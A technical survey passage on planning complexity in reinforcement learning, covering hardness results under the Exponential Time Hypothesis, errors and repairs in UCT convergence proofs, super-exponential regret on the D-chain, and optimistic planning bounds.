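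TensorPlan keeps a set of candidate weights and picks the candidate that predicts the highest value for the starting state. It then tests whether those predictions could be the values of a real policy. For a deterministic policy, every state must have some action whose reward plus predicted next value equals the state's predicted value. The difference between the two sides is zero for that action, so the product of the differences over all A actions is also zero. Expanding that product gives a condition that is linear in products of up to A weights. There are about d^A such products, where d is the number of features. Each failed test rules out a new direction in that larger space, so without noise at most about d^A tests can fail. With ten features, the limit is about 100 failures for two actions and ten billion for ten actions. Once a candidate passes, its optimistic prediction is nearly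 the value its policy achieves, so the policy is nearly optimal.

The following conditions determine whether a polynomial number of calls is enough:

| What is linear | Number of actions | Further conditions | Polynomial number of calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v* | fixed | none | yes |
| q* | fixed | deterministic transitions | yes |
| q* | fixed | random transitions and rewards | left open in 2021 |
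| v* and q*, on reachable states | fixed | none | yes |
| any of the above | at least min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) | none | no |
| q* | any | deterministic transitions and rewards | yes |
| v* and q*, on all states | any | features known in advance | yes |

The "no" holds even when transitions are deterministic and rewards are random. The last row differs from the reachable-states case because features that describe values in every state, including those the agent can never reach, carry more information.

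All these guarantees require someone to supply suitable features without knowing the optimal values. TensorPlan tolerates small departures from exact linearity, but their size is hard to check.

### Few calls, but a long computation

A planner that needs few calls may still need a very long time to compute its actions. Weisz and colleagues left open whether TensorPlan's computation is also polynomial. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) gave strong evidence that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time in general. They considered problems with two actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards, and v* and q* both linear, where polynomially many samples are known to be enough. They showed that if a randomized algorithm could always find a policy within 1/4 of optimal in time polynomial in d, then NP would equal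 RP. Randomized algorithms could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The proof turns 3-SAT into an MDP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. In the three-action version of the MDP, each state is an assignment, and each action flips one of the three variables in a violated clause. Any satisfying assignment differs from the current one in at least one of those variables, so some action always leads closer to it. Reaching it earns a large reward. A run that hits the time limit first earns a reward so rarely that a fast algorithm almost certainly receives only zeros.

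Anyone who has the formula can run this simulator without knowing the solution, so a fast planner could also be used to solve the formula quickly. For formulas with at most one solution, a three-action planner that took time d² would give a solver that takes time of order v^80, which is slow but polynomial. This argument depends on the rewards being random. If they are deterministic too, an algorithm can solve the planning problem in time of order dH.

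Kane and colleagues obtained stronger bounds from a stronger assumption, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Under it, they ruled out planners that run in time d^O(log d/log log d). *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) uses the same hypothesis to derive exponential lower bounds for three actions.

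In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where n is the number of variables. The randomized hypothesis rules out algorithms this fast whether or not they make random choices, so it is false too. P versus NP remains open. The results on planning now stand as follows:

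| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time planner, two actions | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| No planner with time d^O(log d/log log d), two actions | randomized hypothesis | lost its support |
| No planner with time exp(Õ(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)))), three actions | randomized hypothesis | lost its support |
| No planner with time exp(Õ(√H)) when d ≥ H^(log H), three actions | randomized hypothesis | lost its support |
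| Conversions of 3-SAT formulas into planning problems | none | stand |
| Lower bounds on simulator calls | none | stand |

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) also assumes the randomized hypothesis, so any bound it derives from that assumption is likewise conditional on it.

The unsupported bounds could still be true, because the conversions only turn a fast planner into a fast 3-SAT solver, not the reverse. The best general algorithm that Kane and colleagues give for the planning problem still takes time exp(Õ(min(d, √H))). A weaker assumption might also support weaker versions of the bounds. If 3-SAT needed time 2^(v^a) for some a between 0 and 1, the 2023 conversion should still rule out planners much faster than about exp(d^(a/4)) when H is of order d.

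## UCT: what was claimed and what has been proved

UCT needs no features, no softened objective and no fixed tree width. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced it by giving every node of the search tree its own copy of UCB1. In state s at depth d, UCT takes the action a with the largest

Q(s, a, d) + 2C_p √(ln N(s, d) / N(s, a, d)),

where Q is the average discounted return of the simulations that took a there, N(s, d) counts the visits to the node, N(s, a, d) counts the times the search chose a, and C_p is a constant. With C_p = 1/√2 the bonus is exactly that of UCB1. For a horizon of D steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is D times larger, because returns can be as large as D.

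The main theorem in the original UCT paper has two parts. After n simulations, the expected average return at the root differs from the optimal value by O(ln n/n). The probability of recommending a wrong action also goes to zero at a polynomial rate.

Even as stated, the second part of the theorem is weak. The bound on the failure probability after t simulations is a constant times t^(−(ρ/2)(Δ/36)²), where Δ is the smallest gap and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. With Δ = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the exponent is about −0.000035, so halving the bound takes 2^28,800 times as many simulations. UCT did far better in experiments on random game trees with B moves per position and D levels, where it found the right move after on the order of B^(D/2) simulations, much like alpha-beta search. But those experiments used a bonus whose form changed with depth, which the theorem does not cover.

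### A learner below a learner

UCB1's guarantee requires each action to have a fixed expected payoff, which is true only at nodes directly above the leaves. Higher in the tree, an action's expected payoff drifts because other copies of UCB1 choose the later moves while they are still learning. The payoffs at a node also depend on one another, since each one affects which action UCB1 selects next.

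Kocsis and Szepesvári dealt with this by induction from the leaves up. They assumed that the average payoff of each action at a node converges and that large deviations are about as rare as for independent draws. They then argued that the node's own average has the same two properties, so the assumptions also hold at the node above. Their bound on the number of times an inferior action is tried includes a term 2N₀, where N₀ is the number of trials needed for the drift to become small compared with the bonus. The theorem requires N₀ to be finite but gives no value for it.

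The induction fails at the second property. Shah and colleagues traced the error to a lemma in a 2006 companion paper. The lemma requires certain random variables to be conditionally independent, which they are not in UCT. A correct proof of the same statement is probably impossible, because the regret of UCB concentrates only polynomially, even when the payoffs are independent. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed this in 2009, as Shah and colleagues point out.

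A small example shows why. A node has a safe option that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average should approach 0.6. Suppose the risky option pays 0 every time. UCB1 retries it only when the logarithmic term in its exploration bonus has grown enough. This happens about 63 times in 10,000 simulations, so the node's average stays just below 0.5, about 0.1 too low. The chance of 63 zeros in a row is about 10^−25. For 10,000 independent payoffs, the chance of an average 0.1 too low is at most about 10^−87. After a million simulations, the corresponding values are 10^−43 and 10^−8,686. The first falls roughly as n^−7.3, where n is the number of simulations, while the second falls exponentially.

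At the parent node, the chance of a misleading average must fall exponentially with the number of trials n, because a decline at only a power of n would be too slow. Under a logarithmic bonus, the node may try an unpromising action only on the order of ln t times in t visits, and that chance must be kept near t^−4 after so few trials.

### The limit without the rate

Plain UCT converges on a finite tree with bounded rewards, and the proof needs no concentration inequality. Because ln t grows without limit, the search tries every action infinitely often at any node it visits infinitely often. At the leaves, averages converge to their means by the law of large numbers. Once those averages have settled, UCB1 at the next level up picks an action with gap Δ only while the action's bonus is at least about Δ, which happens on the order of ln t/Δ² times in t visits. The share of visits that go to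 inferior actions therefore goes to zero, and the node's average converges to the value of its best action. Repeating this argument at each level up to the root proves convergence with probability 1. Random transitions require only another use of the law of large numbers.

Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write that logarithmic bonuses are not sufficient to prove convergence. This is too strong as a claim about convergence in the limit, but fair as a description of the 2006 induction proof and its convergence rate. Convergence in the limit alone is little help to a planner with a fixed budget, because on some chain-shaped problems convergence can take time super-exponential in the depth.

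### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the induction by assuming less about the payoffs and exploring more. Let X̄ₙ be the average of an action's first n payoffs and μ its limit. They assume that for every z ≥ 1,

P(n(X̄ₙ − μ) ≥ n^η z) ≤ β/z^ξ,

and the same for deviations below μ, with constants β > 1, ξ > 0 and ½ ≤ η < 1. An action tried s times in t visits then gets the bonus

β^(1/ξ) t^(α/ξ) / s^(1−η).

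The bonus is set so that the estimation error exceeds it with probability at most t^−α. UCB1 sets its bonus the same way, but uses a tail bound that decays faster. Setting η = ½ and α = ξ/4 gives a bonus of c t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where c = β^(1/ξ).

The new bonus makes the planner explore much more than UCB1 does. An inferior action can get about 4c²√t/Δ² trials, compared with 8 ln t/Δ² under UCB1. For a gap of 0.3, a million visits and c = 1, that is about 44,000 trials compared with 1,200. The share of visits spent on inferior actions falls as 1/√t, which gives the n^(−1/2) in the final bound.

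In return, the induction works. If α > 2 and ξη(1−η) ≤ α < ξ(1−η), the node's own average has a tail of the same form, with

η′ = α/(ξ(1−η)) and ξ′ = α − 1.

The node above uses these new values. With η = ½, each step towards the root replaces α by (α − 1)/4, and α must still exceed 2 at the root. In a tree of depth three, the values of α from the root downwards must exceed 2, 9 and 37. At depth ten, the value at the bottom level must exceed 611,669.

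The induction gives an error bound of γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)) at the root. Besides deterministic transitions, the theorem requires finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a single best action at every node. The last condition rules out many ordinary games, because playing the same moves in a different order often leads to the same position, so two actions can tie for best.

Because a search shrinks the evaluator's error, its results can be used to train a better evaluator. Shah and colleagues alternate between searching and training, using a nearest-neighbour method on a d-dimensional state space where the optimal value changes smoothly. They reach error ε with about ε^−(d+4) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that any method needs about ε^−(d+2). For d = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, their method uses about a million samples and the lower bound is about 10,000.

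### How large the constants are

The O(n^(−1/2)) hides the factor c, which increases at every level. Take a tree of depth three with two actions per node, random payoffs between −1 and 1 on the last step only, no discounting, and a gap of 0.3 everywhere. At the lowest decision, ξ must be at least 148, and the standard concentration inequality gives c = √(148/e), or about 7.4. For K actions, the formulas of Shah and colleagues make the constant one level up at least

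c′ = 2^(1/ξ′) × (8K/Δ²) × c^(2 + ξ/ξ′).

The ratio ξ/ξ′ is a little above 4, so each level raises c to more than its sixth power. Here c grows from 7.4 to about 4 × 10⁷ and then, at the root, to about 10^51. The main error term at the root is 2(K−1)(2c/Δ)²/√n, which drops below 1 only after about 10^210 simulations. Yet the tree has only eight leaves, and sampling each one 1,000 times would fail to identify the best first move with probability at most about 0.0002.

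These figures describe the proof, and the search itself may do much better. But the theorem's planner uses c in its bonus, so with the prescribed constants it would explore almost evenly for any realistic budget. Computing c also requires the gap Δ, which is unknown before the search. A practical planner replaces c with a small number, so the theorem no longer applies to it. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which scales as t^(1/2)/s, is also polynomial, as Shah and colleagues note, but their theorem does not cover it because η ≥ ½ limits the power of s in the denominator to at most ½.

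### Random transitions

Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the analysis to actions with random outcomes. Their result requires:

- a finite horizon, with finitely many actions and possible next states;
- transition probabilities that stay fixed throughout the search;
- rewards between −R and R, with independent and identically distributed payoffs at the leaves;
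- a unique best action at each decision;
- parameters that satisfy α > 2 and ξη(1−η) ≤ α < ξ(1−η) at every level.

They split each step into a choice and a random transition. For the choice, they use the theorem of Shah and colleagues. For the transition, they show that each outcome's frequency is close to its probability, so the average over outcomes keeps the same η and ξ. Only β grows, by a factor of 2^(ξ+2) R^ξ m^(ξ+1) for m possible next states. This multiplies c by slightly more than 2Rm, and the next choice raises the result to a power greater than six. With R = 1 and three outcomes, a single random transition makes the constant one level up more than 46,000 times larger.

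Cömer and colleagues suggest that anyone who can estimate the smallest gap could calculate the exploration constants, and then a budget that gives an ε-optimal answer with a fixed probability. They call this very powerful for safety-critical uses. With constants like these, the calculated budget would be too large to run. Their experiment used the bonus 2√(√t/s) because computing the exact constants takes too long. On FrozenLake, a small grid world where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, average returns rose as the budget grew from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations.

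Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann had combined polynomial bonuses with random transitions a year earlier. Their planner replaces the average in the backup with a power mean, (average of x^p)^(1/p), which gives more weight to high values. For values of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal weight, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the power mean with p = 4 is 0.67, so poor exploratory moves lower the estimate less. *POLY-HOOT* (Mao and colleagues, 2020) proves a polynomial rate for continuous spaces with deterministic transitions, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) obtains the same rate with random transitions. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the induction to a risk-averse objective.

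### Keeping the payoffs stationary

An algorithm older than UCT avoids the drift altogether. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the value of a state as follows:

1. Choose an action with a UCB rule.
2. Sample a next state from the simulator.
3. Estimate that state's value by running the whole procedure on it afresh, with one step fewer left.
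4. Use the result as the action's payoff, and repeat until the state has used its N samples.

Every recursive call reuses no earlier samples and draws the same number of new ones, so an action's payoffs are independent draws with a fixed mean. That mean is slightly biased because the estimates deeper in the tree are imperfect, but it stays constant, so the ordinary bandit theorem applies. An earlier report on the algorithm by Chang, Fu and Marcus (2002) bounds the bias at the root by O(H ln N/N) for horizon H. The worst-case running time is of order (KN)^H for K actions and, as in sparse sampling, does not depend on the number of states.

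With two actions, three steps and N = 1,000, the running time is of order 8 × 10⁹ and H ln N/N is 0.021. Halving the error takes a little more than twice the N, which multiplies the computation by more than 2^H, or more than 8 at depth three and more than 1,000 at depth ten. For UCT with the polynomial bonus, halving the n^(−1/2) term takes four times the simulations at any depth, but the bound is far larger to begin with.

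Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, keeps the payoffs stationary in another way, by treating each complete policy as one option of a single bandit. UCB1 then has an error of O(ln n/n), the rate originally claimed for UCT, and does not require a unique best policy. However, UCB1 has to try every policy once, and there are K^(NH) policies for N states, K actions and H steps. The machine problem has 64 policies, but a problem with ten states, ten steps and two actions has 2^100, or about 10^30. The faster rate begins only after all of them have been tried, which no planner has the budget to do.

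## Where UCT takes super-exponential time

On some problems, UCT needs more simulations than any computer could run to find a reward that exhaustive search would find in moments. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced the standard example, the D-chain. An agent chooses up to D times whether to stop or continue. Stopping at step d pays 1 − d/D, and continuing all D times pays 1. With D = 10, stopping at the first step pays 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. All payoffs are deterministic. Written as a full binary tree, in which every path below a stop pays the same, the problem has 2^D leaves, only one of which pays 1.

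The payoffs near the start lead the search away from the best payoff. Each time UCT continues and stops later, it receives less than it would have by stopping at once.

### Counting visits along the chain

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects and extends the original proof. Suppose UCT first reaches the end of the chain on simulation m₀ + 1. Let m_d be the number of the first m₀ simulations that continued at least d times.

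On the successful simulation, continuing must have scored at least as high as stopping at every step. At step d, the average for stopping is exactly 1 − d/D. The average for continuing is at most 1 − (d+1)/D, since that is the best payoff found further along. The exploration bonus for continuing must therefore exceed the bonus for stopping by at least 1/D. This has two consequences:

- The search has continued no more often than it has stopped, so m_{d−1} ≥ 2m_d.
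- The bonus for continuing is itself at least 1/D. For UCT this means √(2 ln m_{d−1}/m_d) ≥ 1/D, so m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d/(2D²)).

The count starts from m_{D−1} = 1, because the search tries stopping first at each new node.

For D = 16, 2D² = 512. The doubling rule gives the larger bound near the end of the chain and raises the count from m₁₅ = 1 to m₂ = 2¹³ = 8,192. The exponential rule gives the larger bound for the last two steps. It gives m₁ ≥ e^(8,192/512) = e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and then m₀ ≥ e^(8.9 million/512), or about 10^7537, whereas exhaustive search would check 65,536 leaves.

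| D | Simulations UCT needs, at least | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 34,500 | 16,384 |
| 15 | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 32,768 |
| 16 | 10^7537 | 65,536 |
| 17 | 10^(10^1071) | 131,072 |

For long chains, the number of nested exponentials grows in proportion to D, which is why the growth is called super-exponential.

### Larger bonuses and AlphaZero's rule

Coquelin and Munos also analysed a larger bonus, √(√m_{d−1}/m_d). This is the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues with c = 1. The same argument now gives

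m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d/D²)².

AlphaZero's rule, PUCT, uses the bonus c_puct P √m_{d−1}/(m_d + 1), where P is the prior weight on the action and c_puct is a constant. With a uniform prior and c = c_puct/2, Orseau and Munos obtain

m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d/(cD))².

Repeated squaring makes both bounds double-exponential in D, which is far less than UCT's bound but still hopeless in practice. Applying the stronger of doubling and squaring at each step gives:

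| Rule | D | Simulations needed, at least | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root bonus | 30 | 2^370, about 10^111 | 2^30, about 10⁹ |
| AlphaZero's rule, c = 2 | 20 | 2^357, about 10^107 | 2^20, about 10⁶ |
| UCT | 16 | 10^7537 | 2^16, about 65,000 |

Orseau and Munos's numerical examples do not follow from their formulas. For the square-root bonus at D = 25, they state 2^1024 simulations, but their closed formula gives 2^16. The corresponding figures are 2^2048 and 2^256 for AlphaZero's rule at D = 20, and e^(e^25) and e^32 for UCT at D = 16. Applying the recursions step by step gives somewhat larger values than the closed formulas, such as 2^41 for the square-root bonus.

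### The slip in the original proof

The 2007 proof for the square-root bonus applied squaring all the way from the end of the chain. Done correctly, the first three steps are

m₀ ≥ m₁²/D⁴ ≥ m₂⁴/D^(4(1+2)) ≥ m₃⁸/D^(4(1+2+4)).

Each squaring also squares the divisor accumulated so far, so the exponents to be added double each time, as in 1 + 2 + 4. Coquelin and Munos added 1 + 2 + 3 instead. Their divisor for the whole chain was D^(2D(D−1)), when it should have been D^(4(2^(D−1) − 1)). With the correct divisor, the bound drops below 1 and is uninformative.

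Orseau and Munos repaired the proof by applying the doubling rule first and squaring only once the count is large enough to outweigh the division by D⁴. The bound still grows double-exponentially, but it is much smaller at moderate depths. At D = 20, the original paper stated a bound of 10^156,837 simulations, while the repaired recursion gives only 2^19, which is fewer than the number of leaves.

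That last figure is low because the recursion ignores the bonus for stopping. For UCT, the full condition is

√(2 ln m_{d−1}) × (1/√m_d − 1/√(m_{d−1} − m_d)) ≥ 1/D.

Solving the full condition for the smallest m_{d−1} at each step of a ten-step chain gives counts of 1, 3, 7, 16, 39, 101, 306, 1,358, about 36,600 and about 10^79. The shorter recursion would end at 512. For the square-root bonus at D = 20, the full condition gives about 7 × 10^69, while the shorter recursion gives 2^19.

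Experiments also show that even short chains are hard. Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, ran UCT on the ten-step chain with a range of exploration constants, and it achieved a value of only 0.9 with every one.

### What the bounds assume

In the proof, the search can return to the same leaf any number of times. If every stop ended the game, a planner for deterministic problems could mark each finished leaf, never revisit it, and so reach the end of the chain in D + 1 simulations. Orseau and Munos prevent this by putting an infinite subtree below every stop, so there is always something new to explore there.

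The bound for AlphaZero's rule also assumes a uniform prior. A good predictor can weaken the bound considerably. If the prior puts 0.9 on continuing, the minimum growth per step falls from a factor of 2 to 10/9, and the bound is no longer useful for a 20-step chain, though squaring still takes over on much longer chains. A bad predictor raises the bound. With c_puct = 4, D = 20 and a prior of 0.01 on continuing, the recursion becomes m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d/0.8)², which squares from the first step and gives a bound of about 10^259,000 simulations.

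The third assumption is that each action's value is the plain average of the rewards received. AlphaZero uses a trained network to evaluate positions. If a network valued the positions along the chain more highly than stopping, it would guide the search to the end, and the bound would not apply. Replacing the average with the best payoff found so far would not avoid the bound. Until the search reaches the end, the best payoff beyond step d is still 1/D lower than the payoff for stopping there, so the same inequalities hold.

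AlphaZero's rule can also be very slow on much simpler problems. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a binary tree with a misleading reward of α just below the root on one side and a reward of 1 at depth d on the other. With a uniform prior and c = 1, the rule can need at least (α2^(d−1))² simulations, which grows roughly as the square of the time taken by breadth-first search, which explores the tree level by level. For α = 0.5 and d = 20, this bound is about 69 billion simulations, while breadth-first search visits at most 2.1 million nodes.

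Their own algorithm in effect starts a separate search at every node and divides the effort among these searches according to chosen weights. It solves the D-chain in at most (D+1)2^D visits when the weights are the observed rewards, which is about 22 million visits at D = 20.

### Convergence after a transitory phase

UCT still converges in the limit, because the search eventually reaches the end of the chain. Coquelin and Munos describe the regret as order N₀ + ln n, where n is the number of simulations and N₀ is the length of a transitory phase before the search settles on the best path. (The ln n term comes from the flawed 2006 proof.) An asymptotic statement about n treats N₀ as a constant, but on the D-chain N₀ is super-exponential in D. The n^(−1/2) rate for polynomial bonuses is compatible with the D-chain because its constants also grow enormously with depth.

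The transitory phase continues after the first visit to the best leaf, because one payoff of 1 hardly changes an average over millions of simulations.

On the original D-chain, UCT loses little by missing the best leaf, because it recommends stopping at once and its simple regret is 1/D, or 0.0625 at D = 16. The loss is much larger if every payoff for stopping is halved while the end of the chain still pays 1. Neighbouring payoffs then differ by 1/(2D), so UCT's recursion becomes m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d/(8D²)). At D = 18, UCT needs at least 10^51 simulations to reach the best leaf, although the tree has only 262,144 leaves. Until then, it recommends an action worth 0.47 when 1 is available.

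### Three remedies from 2007

Coquelin and Munos attributed the failure to bonuses that are too small near the root. An action's average includes returns from poor choices the search made further down the tree, so its score can stay below its true value for a very long time.

Their first remedy is to make the bonus grow with the number of levels below a node. For a node at depth d with n visits, the bonus is

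(k_d + 1) √(ln(1/βₙ)/(2n)) + k′_d/n,

where

- k_d = ((1+√2)/√2) × [(1+√2)^(D−d) − 1],
- k′_d = (3^(D−d) − 1)/2,
- βₙ = β/(2Nn(n+1)), with N = 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes in the tree and a permitted failure probability of β.

With probability at least 1 − β, every score is then a true upper bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cumulative regret, measured in expected payoffs, is at most

((1+√2)/2) × [(1+√2)^D − 1] × √(n ln(1/βₙ)) + (3^D − 1)/2.

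This bound is exponential in D instead of super-exponential, but it is still very large. With D = 10 and β = 0.05, the tree has 1,024 leaves, and the bound falls below n, the largest possible regret, only after about 3.6 billion simulations. The larger bonus also slows the search on easy problems. If every leaf on one side of the root has reward 0 and every leaf on the other side has reward 1, the planner still samples both sides almost equally for a time exponential in D.

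Flat-UCB ignores the averages inside the tree and runs a bandit algorithm directly on the leaves. Each leaf gets its own upper bound, and an internal node takes the larger of its children's bounds. With probability at least 1 − β, the cumulative regret never exceeds

6 Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ) ln(2^(D+2)/(Δᵢ²β)),

where the sum runs over the inferior leaves and Δᵢ is the gap between leaf i and the best leaf. The bound does not grow with n. For the ten-step chain and β = 0.05, it is about 657,000. Flat-UCB tries every leaf once, so it finds the payoff of 1 within 1,024 simulations. Its weakness is that it always has 2^D leaves to try, even if they hardly differ.

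The third remedy, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), uses information about how much the leaves differ. Suppose that below an optimal node at depth d, no leaf is more than δ_d worse than the best one. BAST then scores each internal node with the smaller of two bounds:

B = min{ largest B among the children, X̄ + δ_d + cₙ },

where X̄ is the node's average payoff and cₙ is an ordinary confidence bonus. If every δ_d is 0, the method is essentially UCT. If every δ_d is infinite, it is Flat-UCB. In between, it can reject a whole branch without trying all its leaves.

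For δ_d = δγ^d with γ < 1, and any η > 0 such that the smoothness condition holds at every node within η of optimal, the regret is at most

6 |J_η| (1/Δ) ln(4N/(Δ²β)) + (54(3δ)^c/η^(2+c)) ln(4N/(η²β)),

with c = ln 2/ln(1/γ). Here J_η is the set of leaves within η of optimal and Δ is the smallest gap. The cost of near-optimal leaves is the same as in Flat-UCB, but all the other leaves together contribute only the second term, which depends only weakly on D.

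BAST's advantage over Flat-UCB depends on the tree being smooth, and the D-chain is not. Every node along the chain has a leaf with payoff 0 below it, so δ_d has to be 1 and the advantage disappears. Coquelin and Munos tested BAST on a smoother problem, using 2^17 leaves and 10 million simulations to find the maximum of a function with a broad hump of height 0.9 and a narrow peak of height 1. UCT got stuck on the hump, and Flat-UCB lost an average of 0.23 per simulation. BAST did better than both when δ matched the function's steepest slope, and better still with a somewhat smaller value. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because with η = 0.1 its second term alone is about 1.7 × 10⁸, more than the total regret possible in 10 million simulations.

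Random exploration is a more recent alternative. Painter and colleagues tested Boltzmann Tree Search, which chooses actions with probabilities that increase with their estimated values and backs up the best value instead of the average. They prove that its simple regret is at most Ce^(−kn), where the constants C and k depend on the problem. With enough randomness, it found the end of the ten-step chain, but it failed on a 20-step chain, where a uniformly random simulation reaches the end about once in a million attempts. Even with an exponential bound, regret can therefore stay high until the budget runs out.

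Adding an entropy bonus helps the search reach the end of the chain, but it can also change which action the search recommends. When Painter and colleagues lowered the final payoff to 0.5, stopping at once became the best choice, with a value of 0.9. An entropy-regularized planner with weight 1 on entropy still recommended continuing, because the many choices along the chain raised the softened value of continuing to 2.74. Their method DENTS avoids this by using entropy only to guide exploration and choosing the recommended action by ordinary values. With well-chosen settings, DENTS solved the 20-step chain.

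### How often games contain traps

The D-chain is an artificial worst case, but chess contains many positions in which one natural-looking move loses quickly. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position, reached by a player's mistake, from which the opponent can force a win in k moves. In its sample of positions from 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of those reached after 47 moves, counting both sides, offered a move into a trap of level 5 or less. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board.

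Ramanujan and colleagues then tested whether UCT could recognize the traps. Payoffs ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a move into a trap should have been valued near −1. In a position with a level-5 trap, UCT valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056. When the search started inside the trap, UCT found the forced win at level 3, but at level 5 its estimate stayed above −0.15 even with ten times as many nodes as needed by minimax, an exhaustive search that assumes best play by both sides. UCT spent nearly 70% of its simulations below the depth at which the win was already decided.

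Soft traps, where a bad move gives the opponent a significant advantage but not necessarily a forced win, are more common. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), the same researchers compared 2-level and 8-level minimax searches and found at least one soft trap in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. UCT remained uncompetitive even with a better evaluation of positions. With 50,000 iterations and the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess, it played only about as well as a 2-level minimax search using the same function.

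These results do not show that chess contains D-chains, because a trap needs only one strong reply that the search overlooks, while a D-chain needs a misleading payoff at every step. In artificial two-player games with a few critical moves, Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT's running time grew exponentially rather than super-exponentially with the depth of those moves, by a factor of about 2.4 for every two levels.

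Averaging adds to the delay. If a node has average value v after n visits and every later payoff is 1, raising the average to τ takes another n(τ − v)/(1 − τ) visits. After 10,000 visits with an average of 0, reaching 0.7 takes about 23,000 more visits.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how often a chess move other than the best one changes which side is winning, using deep searches by the engine Stockfish as a substitute for the true outcome. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move did so.

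They then built artificial games in which every such alternative loses, and UCT chose the right move less often as its budget grew from 10 to 100,000 iterations. At greater depth, good and bad branches contain increasingly similar shares of winning positions, so averaging makes them harder to tell apart. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even when UCT evaluates every position perfectly, provided its exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a budget of N nodes. At N = 100 that is about 330, far above normal settings, but in their experiments the decline also occurred at much lower values. It almost disappeared when only half of the alternatives were losing. More exploration helps UCT in the D-chain, but it can therefore make UCT's decisions worse in games where most mistakes are decisive.

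## Optimistic planning: bounds that improve on easier problems

UCT gets stuck when the score of a good branch stays below its true value. An optimistic planner instead scores each branch with an upper bound on its value that remains correct throughout the search. In *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems*, Hren and Munos (2008) developed the method for problems with deterministic rewards and transitions.

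Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let u(a) be the discounted rewards along an action sequence a of length d. All later rewards together add between 0 and γ^d/(1−γ), so the best value achievable after a lies between u(a) and

b(a) = u(a) + γ^d/(1−γ).

The algorithm, OPD (optimistic planning for deterministic systems), works like this:

1. Find the leaf with the largest b.
2. Expand it by simulating all K actions there.
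3. When the budget runs out, take the first action on the path to the leaf with the largest u.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the first simulations return a reward of 1 for action A and 0.5 for action B. The bounds are 1 + 9 = 10 and 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so OPD expands A. If the two actions available after A return rewards of 0.2 and 0, their bounds are 1 + 0.18 + 8.1 = 9.28 and 9.1. OPD then expands B, because its bound is still 9.5 and no sequence that starts with A can be worth more than 9.28.

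### From near-optimal nodes to a regret rate

Let V* be the optimal value at the root and V(a) the best value achievable after starting with a. Some leaf always lies on an optimal path, and its b is at least V*. The leaf that OPD expands has the largest b, so its b is at least V* too, which means that

V* − V(a) ≤ V* − u(a) ≤ γ^d/(1−γ).

OPD therefore never expands a node outside the set of near-optimal nodes, those with V* − V(a) ≤ γ^d/(1−γ). The growth rate of this set is κ, the near-optimal branching factor: depth d has roughly κ^d such nodes, with κ between 1 and K. Leurent and Maillard (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, set out the rest of the proof. If the deepest expanded node is at depth D, then n expansions satisfy

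n ≤ C(1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^D)

for some constant C, so for κ > 1, D is at least about log n/log κ. The recommended leaf has a u at least as large as that of the deepest expanded node, so the simple regret is at most γ^D/(1−γ). Substituting for D gives a regret of order

n^(−log(1/γ)/log κ).

If κ = 1, the regret falls exponentially in n. At γ = 0.9, cutting the regret by a factor of 100 takes about 44 more levels of depth, so the number of expansions grows by a factor of about κ^44. Ignoring constants:

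| κ | Exponent of n | Expansions for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.16 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 10^13 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 10^30 |

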